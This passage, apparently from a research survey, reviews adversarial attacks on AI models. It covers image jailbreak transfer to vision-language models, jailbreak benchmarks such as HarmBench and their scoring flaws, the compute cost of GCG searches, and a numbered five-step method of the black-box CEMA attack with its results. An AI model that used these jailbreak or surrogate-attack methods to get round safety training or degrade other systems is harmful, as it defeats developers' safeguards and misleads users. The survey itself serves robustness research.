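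When the surrogates were eight close relatives of the victim, the score on the victim was near its maximum. Even this approach failed on one victim trained in two stages, first the connection between the image encoder and the language model, then both the connection and the language model. The surrogates were trained in a single stage.

These jailbreaks may have failed where the image attacks on GPT-4o's picture descriptions succeeded because the two had to change different things. The attacks on descriptions only had to change what the picture seemed to show, and image encoders trained on similar data probably represent that in similar ways. A jailbreak has to steer the language model through its connection to the encoder, which each developer trains separately. The two-stage result fits this explanation, though Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't yet understand the difference. They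 also stress that their failure to find transferable images doesn't prove that none exist.

### Many attacks on many models

Early papers on jailbreaks were hard to compare because they used different requests and different definitions of success. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), following Zou and colleagues, counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of 29 phrases typical of refusals. Under this rule, a nonsensical answer counts as a success, while a harmful answer that includes the word "illegal" counts as a failure because that word is on the list.

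*HarmBench* (2024), an early attempt at a common standard, ran 18 attack methods on 33 language models. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) credits it with a clearly stated threat model, a fixed set of harmful behaviours and reproducible scoring. The behaviours include requests involving copyright or images, and requests with a realistic context, which raise success rates considerably. A trained classifier judges the answers and agrees with human judges about as often as GPT-4 does.

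Running every attack on every model gives 594 combinations. If each is tested on 100 requests (a round number for illustration), the tester has to generate and judge 59,400 answers. Searching for the adversarial prompts takes far more computation. GCG alone would need about 846 million forward passes to find a separate string for each request on each of 33 models.

A shared string for each model, computed from 25 requests, would reduce this to about 212 million. Once the tester has computed a string, trying it on all 33 models takes little further computation, but this measures how well the string transfers more than how robust each model is. To rank the models, the tester needs to run a separate search on each one, as with image classifiers.

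Later benchmarks address parts of this problem. JailbreakBench publishes attack strings so others can rerun an attack without repeating the search, although developers can train their models on published strings. StrongREJECT grades how useful a harmful answer is, because some jailbreaks get a model to agree but produce a poor answer.

*HarmBench* also uses its attacks for training, and reports that including a strong automated attack in a model's safety training gave the best robustness against GCG at the time. A faster search also reduces the compute needed for this kind of training.

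### Several text tasks through one surrogate

The attacks on chat models reuse one string across requests. *Multi-task Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Model with Few-shot Queries* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) instead reuses an altered text across tasks, such as classifying the emotion in a sentence and translating it into two languages. Its attack, CEMA, has access only to the victim model's final outputs.

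CEMA replaces all the tasks with a single made-up classification task:

1. Submit about 100 texts to the victim and collect its output for every task.
2. Turn each text and its outputs into lists of numbers, join the lists, and sort the results into two clusters.
3. Train a classifier to predict a text's cluster from the text alone. This is the surrogate.
4. Attack the surrogate with several existing methods for text classifiers, and keep the altered texts that remain similar to the original.
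5. Train six more classifiers on random samples of the same data, and choose the altered text that fools the most of them.

The idea is that an attacker can harm all the tasks together through a label that underlies them. In Wang and colleagues' example, a model answers whether an animal is a mammal, whether it can fly and how many legs it has. Altering an image to make a cat look like a bird should change all three answers.

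Against victims that combine public classifiers and translation models, CEMA changed the predicted label of 59.6% to 80.8% of texts with 100 queries in total. The competing attacks on classifiers reached at most 47.1% and used between about 15,000 and 83,000 queries, with a limit of 55 per text. CEMA needs so few because it queries the victim only to train the surrogate, then attacks every text without querying the victim again. Training takes about four minutes per classifier on one graphics card, or 24 minutes for six.

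BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 1 by its overlap with a reference translation, so a lower score means more damage. CEMA usually did the most damage, but on one English-to-French model it lowered the score to 0.23, while three attacks built for translation lowered it to between 0.19 and 0.22.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, since replaced by newer models, were harder to attack. CEMA changed the label for 36% of texts on average and lowered BLEU to 0.32 (the paper's introduction gives 0.43, which doesn't match its results). Deleting the last letter of 40% of the words, which requires no queries or surrogate model, changed the label for 16% of texts and gave a BLEU of 0.57. Some of CEMA's success may therefore come from misspellings that would make any model less accurate, since two of the attacks it uses can alter single characters.

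The results also leave some doubt about the explanation. Replacing the pretrained encoder in the second step with a simple code that contains no information about meaning hardly changed the success rate. If the clusters had to capture something fundamental about the texts, the success rate should have dropped. A useful check would be to train the surrogate on random clusters and see how much of the effect remains.

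In a test with six tasks, CEMA changed the labels on over 60% of texts and kept BLEU below 0.3. Its success rates are measured separately for each task, so they don't show how often a single text succeeded on all six.
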